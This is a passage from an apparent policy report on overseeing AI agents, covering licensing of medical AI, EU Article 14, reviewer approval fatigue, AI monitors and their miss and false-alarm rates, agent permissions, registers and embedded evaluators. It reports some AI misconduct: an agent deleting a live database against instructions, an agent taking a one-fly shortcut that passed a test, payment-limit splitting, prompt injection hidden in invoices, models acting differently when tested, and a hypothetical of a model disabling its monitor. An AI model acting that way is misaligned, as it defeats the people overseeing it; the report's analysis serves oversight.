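Other states are divided on this question. *Governing AI in Mental Health*, a review of legislation in all 50 states, describes bills in Oklahoma, Texas, Rhode Island and Massachusetts that would require professionals to supervise or continuously monitor mental-health AI. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that some states have passed laws reserving professional licences for humans. Two policy groups have drafted model bills that take the opposite approach. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would create a new kind of state-licensed healthcare provider for AI services. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* covers any AI, however independent, whose work for a particular patient would count as practising medicine if a professional did it.

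### Who or what should hold the licence

Licensing the AI system itself would let examiners test the thing that does the work, and revoking the licence would take every copy out of use. But it is hard to decide what counts as the system. OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face break-in showed how much a model's conduct depends on the software and instructions it runs with. A licence for the base model alone would leave out much of what determines how it behaves with patients. Bressman and his co-authors partly deal with this by having each hospital vet its own version.

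Under Garfield's approval and the Cicero Institute's bill, the organisation that runs the AI holds the licence. An organisation can buy insurance, pay compensation and appoint people to answer for mistakes, and it can lose its right to operate. It also controls the AI's instructions and tools. But an organisation's good procedures don't prove that its AI gives good advice, and a regulator that inspected firms one at a time could miss a fault in a model they all used.

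In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes requiring engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. She blames bad AI partly on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. Under her proposal, the profession would develop technical standards and police itself. FINRA already does something similar, on a smaller scale, by registering the people who design trading algorithms.

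Licensing the engineers who build AI systems would restore some of the personal restraint that software lacks. An engineer who could lose her career over an unsafe product would have a strong reason to object to its release, and her employer would find it harder to replace her with someone more obedient. But hundreds of people may work on one model, and none of them can predict everything it will learn. An exam could test whether an engineer knows how to evaluate a model for dangerous advice, but passing it wouldn't show that the model she helped build is fit to prescribe. Licensing also restricts who may work, which can raise prices.

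Regulators can license AI systems, the organisations that use them, and the engineers who work on them. In aviation, they approve the design of an aircraft, the airline that flies it, its pilots, and many of the engineers who maintain it. For medical and legal AI, licensing the organisation is the best place to start, because it can then be held liable in court or shut down. The regulator could then require approval of each AI system as a condition of that licence. Licensing engineers would add less until there is more agreement on what a competent AI engineer should know.

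### When the model changes

A developer can replace the model behind an AI doctor overnight, whereas a human doctor changes little in the month after she passes her exams. The licensing proposal's yearly tests could therefore leave a new fault undetected for months. An update also introduced Waymo's school bus fault.

Under the Doctronic agreement, the AI is expected to be updated regularly and trained on clinical results, but no clause restarts the doctors' reviews when the system changes. The company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more medications after doctors found it overcautious. That may well help patients, but the extra approvals would come from cases that the present version treats as doubtful, which the published agreement rates for renewals don't cover.

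Frequent changes to a model also make its error rate harder to estimate. Suppose doctors review 100 cases a month and the developer changes the model every month. If each change could affect any decision, no version would have more than 100 reviewed cases. Even after ten years without a serious error, the reviews could not rule out a 3% rate of serious errors in the current version.

The amount of retesting should match the size of the change. Adding a newly discovered drug interaction to a list needs a quick check, while replacing the language model needs something close to a new trial. Repeating the whole trial after every change would be too strict, because a company might put off correcting a dangerous fault if the correction meant another 1,250 reviews. The FDA already agrees to some future changes to AI devices in advance, and a licensing board could do the same.

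Software can be retested faster than any doctor. A developer could run all 1,250 earlier cases through the new version in an afternoon, and doctors would need to review only the decisions that had changed. This test could miss errors, because the recorded patients answered the old version's questions. A new version might fail to ask about bleeding, and the recording would still supply the answer. The developer might also have trained the new version on those same cases. Doctors should therefore also approve its first prescriptions for real patients, at least after a large change.

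A licensed company that builds its product on another company's model may not control when the product changes, because the supplier can update or withdraw the model. A licence would have to name the version it covers and require the supplier to give notice of changes. When the supplier retired a popular version, every product built on it would need retesting at about the same time.

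## Whether human review of agents works

Utah's pilots rely on the doctor who checks an AI system's prescription to notice if it is wrong, and Coupa's payments agent relies on whoever approves its batches to catch errors in them. In human review, a person checks an agent's action before it takes effect or soon after. This is an obvious way to oversee agents because it copies the rule that a second clerk releases the first clerk's payments, but an agent can prepare far more payments than any clerk.

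### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely with a button or similar procedure.

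Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. This is a weak safeguard, since a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still skim the 150th payment in a batch.

The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a wanted person's face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a wrong match can have serious consequences, and one of the two people may be the system's operator. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if applying it would be disproportionate, although someone could lose their liberty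 because of a wrong match in those fields.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed it (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those inside other products, according to the Council of the EU's statement on the amendments, *Artificial Intelligence*.

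It is also unclear how Article 14 will apply to agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that the Act doesn't define "agent" and that whether a system is high-risk depends on the job it does. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, but one that processes invoices normally isn't, unless it also judges people's creditworthiness. An agent like Coupa's would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, as would most agents that write code. The EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents by early 2026. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

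In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) think that reviewing an agent's actions is the wrong model. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. If she approves every reply, the agent saves her little time. If she only checks the overall pattern of replies once a month, she may find out too late that it has been discussing unpublished work with journalists. Baum and colleagues would have her set rules before the agent starts, including when it must stop and ask her, and revise them after inspecting what it did. They argue that this could count as oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It would save her a lot of reading, but she would have to foresee most of the situations in which the agent ought to ask.

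Regulators will also have to decide how companies must prove that their oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials. A company could pass a checklist by having a stop button and a trained reviewer, while a trial would measure how many of the system's mistakes the reviewer catches. The evidence so far suggests that many companies would do poorly in such a trial.

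### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Psychologists documented automation bias long before language models existed. In aviation, it led people to overlook problems that an automated system did not flag and to follow its incorrect advice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Both conditions are common in offices, where approving an agent's work takes one click and people whose company has just paid for the agent are often inclined to view it favourably.

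Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, applied this kind of evidence to government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some US courts, for instance, use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the judge is supposed to correct its mistakes. Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of such algorithms and concluded that people mostly could not do what the policies expected. He also thought the policies did harm by making it easier for governments to adopt flawed software and then blame the person checking it. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight would work before they relied on it. Article 14 calls for effective oversight but does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

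The algorithms Green wrote about gave a judge one score at a time, but an agent can ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about a certain kind of command.

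An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people were careless, because most commands are harmless. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to show them commands known to be dangerous and count how many they stop.

Anthropic tested how well people reviewing an AI agent's commands stop the dangerous ones, according to the software vendor Hyrax. The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. An AI classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

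If one reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, adding a second who is equally good and makes independent mistakes would raise the total to only about 25% (1 − 0.864²). The gain would be smaller if the same stream of requests tires both reviewers. A two-person rule therefore would not solve approval fatigue, though it may work much better for a police officer who has two photographs to compare and no queue of other requests waiting.

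Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was replacing the user's approval with its own classifier. The testers may also have taken less care than people whose own files were at risk. The test covers only one kind of review, in which each decision is small and interrupts other work. Utah's doctors, who reviewed whole cases and had a professional duty to do it properly, disagreed with 9% of Doctronic's recommendations to renew a prescription. However, nobody planted dangerous renewals to see how many the doctors would catch.

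Claude Code's users also paid more attention when they were asked about something that mattered. When the agent presented a plan for a whole piece of work, they rejected it 39% of the time. In an earlier Anthropic study, which Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises, experienced users approved fewer single actions by hand but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. They had moved from checking every step to watching for trouble, as a sensible manager does with a trusted employee, but this works only if the trouble is visible.

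### Twice the code and no more reversals

The best evidence of how review changes when agents speed up work comes from a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. They counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them.

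The average developer proposed 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them. The company also had more developers by then, so the total roughly tripled. The number of reviewers rose by only half, so each had about twice as many changes to look at. The table below converts He and colleagues' percentages into approximate numbers, starting from 100 proposed changes before the order.

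| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before but could not keep up, and about nine times as many changes went through without any human review. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, and the share of changes they looked at rose from 19% to 84%.

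The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human reviewers had been stopping many serious errors, and nothing had replaced them, more bad code should have reached the product and developers should have had to reverse more of it. The finding therefore counts against the fear that quality collapses as soon as people read less of the code.

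The study's count of reversed changes does not show that human review was useless. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may have kept reading the riskiest changes. Some of the damage may also take years to appear. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing it, and fewer people were reading the code. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss hidden defects, breakdowns in service and code that will be hard to maintain. Review also has benefits that a count of reversals does not measure, such as teaching reviewers how a colleague's part of the system works.

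A company could separate these explanations by sending a random half of its low-risk changes through without human review and comparing the defects in the two halves a year later. He and colleagues could only observe what the company they studied chose to do. That company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and much recent code.

Other projects report the same pressure on reviewers. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents reported more changes to review since AI-written changes became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code was rising while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

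### Reviewers who lose the skill to review

Relieving approval fatigue is not always enough to make someone a good reviewer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents erodes, over months, the abilities that supervision needs. They take the idea from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation gives operators less practice at a task but still leaves them to handle the hardest cases. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were in this position when the autopilot disconnected.

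A programmer might hand routine work to a coding agent and approve the results. Because she writes less code herself, she might get worse at reading it and know less about the system. She might then rely on shortcuts, such as trusting code because it passed its tests or an explanation because it is fluent. If the agent's developer treats her approvals as a sign of good work during training, the next version may learn to produce work that looks convincing to a tired reader.

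The evidence is stronger for people who are learning than for experienced staff. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not much faster on average. For experienced staff, Mitchell and colleagues rely more on self-reports. They suggest that the training loop could happen but do not show that it has.

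They expect some readers to reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. The distinction is fair, but people do adapt to supervising others' actions. New managers learn which employees need watching and which reports they can skim. A supervisor has less time to learn this about an agent whose model changes every few months.

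In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that putting a person in the process is not enough to count as oversight. They say a person can usefully intervene only if she knows what the system can do, can see what it is doing and has real control over it. Passi is an author of both critiques, so they are not fully independent.

Seeing what an agent is doing can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh describe a test in which a team of five agents had to find the two US cities farthest apart from west to east among those where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words that few users would read to check the names of two cities.

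Reading only the answer is also risky, because a flawed method can produce an acceptable result. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on data about fruit flies. One task was to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. An agent used the data from just one fly. By luck, that fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they checked the agent's method. On another day's data, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong result.

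Passi and Singh also point out that a reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one. A reviewer who has found no errors in 2,000 payments has less reason to keep looking than one who finds an error in every tenth payment.

### Asking people to review less

Most proposals for improving human review would have people check fewer things more carefully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants agents to refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. An approver with ten minutes for one of Coupa's average batches of 170 payments can spend three and a half seconds on each. If she checks only the five that go to new bank accounts, she has two minutes for each, which is enough time to phone a supplier.

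Choosing the five is difficult. A company can easily write a rule that sends a person every payment to a new account, or every command that permanently deletes data, but a rule that catches e-mails that will offend an important customer is much harder to write. If the agent decides which actions are uncertain, its worst mistakes may be among those it rates as certain. Many small actions can also add up to a large harm, as with the research leader whose agent gives away a little more to each journalist. A company that reviews only irreversible actions also needs to limit how much the agent can do in total between checks, because the damage grows with the agent's speed and the time before anyone notices.

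Another way to improve review is to check a sample of the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose this for companies that use AI to develop AI, though unusually, their auditors would check whether the staff understand the work. The auditors would study an experiment or a piece of software, then question the people responsible for up to about 90 minutes, as in an oral exam. The staff could use AI to find their way around the material but not to answer. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until somebody could.

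The arithmetic is the same as for the prescription reviews in Utah. If a quarter of projects would fail such an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in 20 would fail, 17 audits would have a 58% chance, and auditors would need 90 to reach 99%. Random audits can reveal that a company has generally lost track of its own work, but auditors would also have to look for warning signs to find the one project that will cause a disaster.

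Nobody has tried these audits yet. One reason to expect them to help is that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully in a 1996 experiment cited by Bodkin and colleagues. But if people don't have time to check, accountability can't make them more careful, and the audit only establishes in advance who will be blamed for mistakes.

Other changes are meant to keep the reviewer alert. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having her write down her own decision before she sees the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence hers. They also suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI so that she keeps her skills. They would not give the job to anyone who benefits from approving the agent's work, or judge reviewers by how many items they get through. These changes are cheap and many offices could make them right away, but they slow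 the work down. Mitchell and colleagues also admit that people tend to dislike software that makes them think harder.

A well-chosen display can also save the reviewer time. In the biology laboratory, one task was to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs on one chart. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines did not rise and fall in turn, he knew at a glance that something had gone wrong. But if the agent shifted every label by one video frame, the lines still looked fine. Similarly, a payments screen that highlighted changed bank details would make one kind of fraud obvious but leave other kinds no easier to detect.

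I think planted errors are the most useful of these ideas. A company adds a few known mistakes to the agent's output and counts how many the reviewer finds. Airports test security staff this way by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. Planted errors give the reviewer a reason to keep looking even when the agent is nearly perfect, and the company learns whether its human review works. Regulators could ask for this count under Article 14. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the results could be used to watch and grade staff. A company that wants honest figures should respond to a low score by changing the workload before it blames the reviewer.

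### Using AI to watch AI

For the fastest agents, even selective human review may be too slow. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified in September 2026 that detailed human supervision of agents is often impossible and that companies use AI to watch AI. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An AI monitor watches other AI systems and flags or stops suspect actions. One example is the classifier that replaced most of Claude Code's permission requests. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

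Monitors have advantages over people. They can check every action before it takes effect, at any hour. In Anthropic's test, the classifier's success rate stayed flat through long sessions, while the testers' fell by more than two-thirds. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments caught nearly every cheat. A monitor can also deal with harms that a simple limit cannot measure, for instance by checking what a folder contains before an agent deletes it.

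The classifier caught 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, which is still a low rate when the harm is irreversible. It let through 116, and it would probably miss similar commands wherever it runs.

Monitors also raise false alarms, and a monitor's catch rate means little without its false alarm rate. Suppose agents issue a million commands, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor that catches 89% of the dangerous commands and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones will raise 89 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one in 100 alarms will be real, and a person who has to review them all will soon be approving the flagged commands as automatically as before. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one safe command in 11,000.

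The monitor may also share the agent's blind spots. A person is usually a more independent check, but adds little if she misses most dangerous commands. If a reviewer catches 13.6% of them and her mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, adding her to the classifier raises the share caught from 89% to 90.5%. She would contribute far more by reviewing plans, or the few actions for which the monitor's result is uncertain.

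Planted commands test how well a monitor recognises ordinary danger, but not how well it would handle the harder case of a capable agent that is trying to hide what it does. Researchers have designed control methods meant to work even if the agent is untrustworthy. Bodkin and colleagues note that nobody has yet made a full argument, backed by evidence, that such methods make a powerful and possibly hostile system safe to use.

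Some developers hope to overcome this difficulty through interpretability research, which studies the internal activity that produces a model's output. That activity might reveal an intention that the model's actions and written reasoning do not. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that tools for translating this activity into text already form the basis of monitors that the company runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's commercial incentive to sound more confident makes this warning more credible, though the warning concerns these tools and not monitors that judge commands.

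People and monitors can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A monitor can check every command, which people demonstrably can't. People can judge whether the plan makes sense and whether the agent should be doing the job at all, and Claude Code's users seem willing to reject a plan they don't like. A company should plant errors to test how well people and monitors catch them, separately and together, and repeat the test whenever it changes the agent or the monitor. It also needs a few people who still do the work themselves, because otherwise nobody at the company will be able to tell which errors to plant.

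## Managing and inspecting agents as staff are managed

Employers usually control their staff by deciding what each person may do, keeping records, and suspending people who break the rules, as well as by reviewing their work. In a September 2026 article, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and three other lawyers at the firm Debevoise & Plimpton propose adapting these controls to AI agents. They start from the position that a company keeps all its legal duties when it hands work to an agent.

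Under this proposal, a company would separate an agent's access (what it can reach) from its authority (what it may do). The company would back up its written instructions with technical limits. It would periodically test agents that have significant authority, partly by trying to trick them. If an agent exceeded its authority, the company could restrict its permissions, reconfigure or retrain it, suspend it, or retire it permanently.

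The lawyers accept that no system of controls can prevent all misconduct, but they think that if an agent misbehaves, good controls also help the company show that it acted responsibly. That gives companies a reason to adopt controls, though not necessarily effective ones.

### One agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. A new clerk would get her own login, and so should the agent. Bain's *Agentic AI governance risk and controls for business leaders* recommends treating each agent like an employee, with its own identity, credentials and job description. (Wiles's experiment is a reason not to call it an "employee", though.) If the agent uses the finance manager's login, her name will appear in the log beside payments she never saw. Several copies of an agent may share one login, so the wholesaler should also record which copy made each payment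 and which version of the model it ran.

The payment system may let both the clerk and the agent pay any supplier any amount. The clerk's manager tells her to pay only approved invoices of up to $5,000, and mostly trusts her to obey. Instructions are a less dependable way to limit an agent. For example, the coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 had been told to change nothing. The wholesaler should program the payment system to reject any payment over $5,000, so that what the agent can do is closer to what it is allowed to do.

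A $5,000 limit on single payments still leaves gaps. The agent might split a $12,000 invoice into three payments of $4,000. A clerk would know that this defeats the purpose of the limit and could get her fired, but an agent may treat it as a way to finish the task. An agent stuck in a loop could also send thousands of $5,000 payments. If the agent normally pays out $48,000 a day, a daily cap of $60,000 would leave room for that and stop such a loop after at most 12 payments.

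Separating duties, so that whoever enters new bank details can't also release the payment, works less well when copies of one agent do both jobs, because a forged letter that fools one will probably fool the other. A simpler safeguard is to deny the paying agent permission to change bank details and have a person phone the supplier about any change.

Unlike most clerks, agents may also follow instructions planted in the documents they handle. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) note in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that researchers have tested how text from untrusted sources can redirect agents that use tools. For example, an invoice might include an instruction in tiny print to send all future payments to another account. A clerk would find this suspicious, but an agent might follow it.

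The log should let someone reconstruct each payment, including the invoice, the agent's command, the rule that permitted it and anyone who approved it. Even a complete log doesn't correct mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources on agents, mostly research papers. Forty clearly described how the agent's commands reached its tools, and 37 described how the system recorded its actions. Only six made clear where somebody could stop the agent before it acted. Four covered whether the checker was independent, two covered how to repair a mistake, and one covered how an affected person could object.

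Shi and DiFranzo chose sources for their technical detail, and companies may have controls that they don't publish, so the counts can't show how many agents lack a way to repair mistakes. They do suggest that designers think much less about repair than about logging. A supplier whose money went to the wrong account needs a reference number for the payment and the name of someone who can correct the mistake. Even a perfect log is of little use to the supplier if only the wholesaler can read it.

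A new clerk might spend her first month on small invoices while a manager checks everything. The agent could start by preparing payments for a person to release, then release those under $500 itself, and reach the $5,000 limit only after passing tests. Chandrasekhar and colleagues want tests of whether an agent keeps to its restrictions, protects sensitive information, waits for human approval and resists attempts to widen its authority. The wholesaler could send its agent 300 forged invoices in one night, along with urgent messages from a fake chief executive. If the agent paid none, the wholesaler could be about 95% confident that the agent would pay no more than 1% of similar forgeries.

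Agents need checks after they start the job as well as before. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions research by OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, which found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. New clerks are also on their best behaviour during probation. The law firm Jones Walker recommends continuing to take random samples from outside the normal review queue, so that reviewers can't guess which work will get close attention. It also recommends audits that look for right answers reached for the wrong reasons. A major change to the model should restart the probation, as it should for a medical AI system.

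A clerk who paid 15 invoices twice might get a warning, then training, and eventually suspension or dismissal. If the agent makes the same mistake, warning it is useless, but the wholesaler can cut its limit to $500 within minutes. The wholesaler can also suspend the agent on a suspicion too weak to justify suspending a clerk, because the agent loses no wages and needs no hearing.

Retraining is harder, because the wholesaler probably rents the model and can change only its instructions, tools and permissions. Replacing the agent with another that runs on the same model may also achieve little.

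Suspending an agent also takes some preparation. Someone has to cancel any payments the agent has scheduled, withdraw access from other agents it has given work to, and pay the suppliers in the meantime. Jones Walker wants companies to support staff who stop an agent when something looks even slightly wrong, so that stopping it is normal behaviour.

### What FINRA and Singapore ask of companies

US brokers already have a legal duty to do part of this. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains that FINRA treats its rules as technology-neutral, so firms remain responsible for compliance when they use generative AI. On 27 January 2026 FINRA published observations on agents in particular, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). It warned that agents lack human judgement and the unwritten knowledge that experienced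 staff have. It also warned that agents may exceed their authority, or take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct a decision, according to Mondaq's *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI*.

FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put human review, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. These are close to the Debevoise lawyers' controls, but FINRA sets no limits. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes agents that devise and carry out trading strategies, and asks firms for feedback to inform future guidance. Brokers must still apply the Market Access Rule's automatic limits to a trading agent's orders, but they have much less guidance for agents that answer customers' questions.

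Singapore launched a framework for all kinds of AI agents on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as the first in the world. Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework covers agents that make payments, and that the government agency behind it warns of automation bias.

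Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework also covers companies that use other companies' agents. A wholesaler in Singapore could ignore the framework without breaking the law, but it would still be legally accountable if its agent misdirected a payment.

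Both regulators let the company choose the limits. This is sensible up to a point, since $5,000 may be too high for a corner shop and far too low for a shipping line. But a company can also choose a bad limit, and nobody outside will know until money goes missing.

### Agent identifiers and registers

Regulators can't inspect agents that they don't know exist. Companies are finding it easier to keep a list of their own agents because, as Bain notes, the major software platforms now include agent identities and registries. But identity is still a recurring problem with agents, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership, because companies spent decades building their access controls for people.

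An internal list doesn't help a supplier or bank outside the company that deals with the agent. It would help to register agents publicly, as Hadfield proposes, and to tie each one to a legally responsible person or company, as Blycha and colleagues suggest. The payments agent's entry could list the wholesaler, the person who can stop the agent, the model version, the payments the agent may make and the date its permission expires. A supplier's website could then check that the agent acts for the wholesaler, much as a bank checks a signature against a list of people who may sign. If the developer later found a fault in that version of the model, a regulator could use the register to find every company that ran it.

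The register would need to list each job that a company gives to agents, not every copy, since some copies last for only a fraction of a second. The named person should also have the power to stop the agent. Otherwise, the company would only be naming someone to blame. Some agents, such as a hobbyist's e-mail assistant, are not worth registering, because doing so would create a lot of paperwork and add little safety. A sensible law would start with agents that can move money or change other people's records.

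US Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September 2026. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology for guidelines on how organisations should track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such guidelines would help companies keep compatible records, but would fall far short of a public register.

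### Outside inspectors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The wholesaler can't see how the developer trained and tested the model, however well it manages its agent. Outside inspectors have started to examine developers' work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so the company wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

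Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, and METR can object in public without revealing what it removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs approval to publish.

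Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. The company concedes the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. US law lets federal bank examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them, and their agencies can order it to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers.

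Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that an accountant with METR's social ties to AI companies would probably have to decline the audit. METR itself disclosed those ties. In *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (Global Security Mag), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents, whereas large banks get whole teams of examiners.

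METR can tell the public if it finds a serious problem, which is one advantage it has over bank examiners, whose findings are mostly confidential. The threat of publicity could be strong for a company that markets itself on safety, though it would work slowly against an immediate danger. Legal powers don't guarantee quick action either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, many of its supervisors' warnings were still unresolved.

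OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access", and in November the company named four "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their jobs. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce will assess the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

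Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who says that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

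Apollo's six researchers have four months and will publish two reports. If an employee tells them that a model tried to disable its monitor, they can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they may report the refusal. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is a serious gap, because even excellent assessments could miss a broken commitment that they weren't set up to check.

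Better access would not fully solve the problem, because someone has to act on the findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants some of those tools in law, and on 30 November he proposed embedded evaluators and a government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

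### Three bills before Congress

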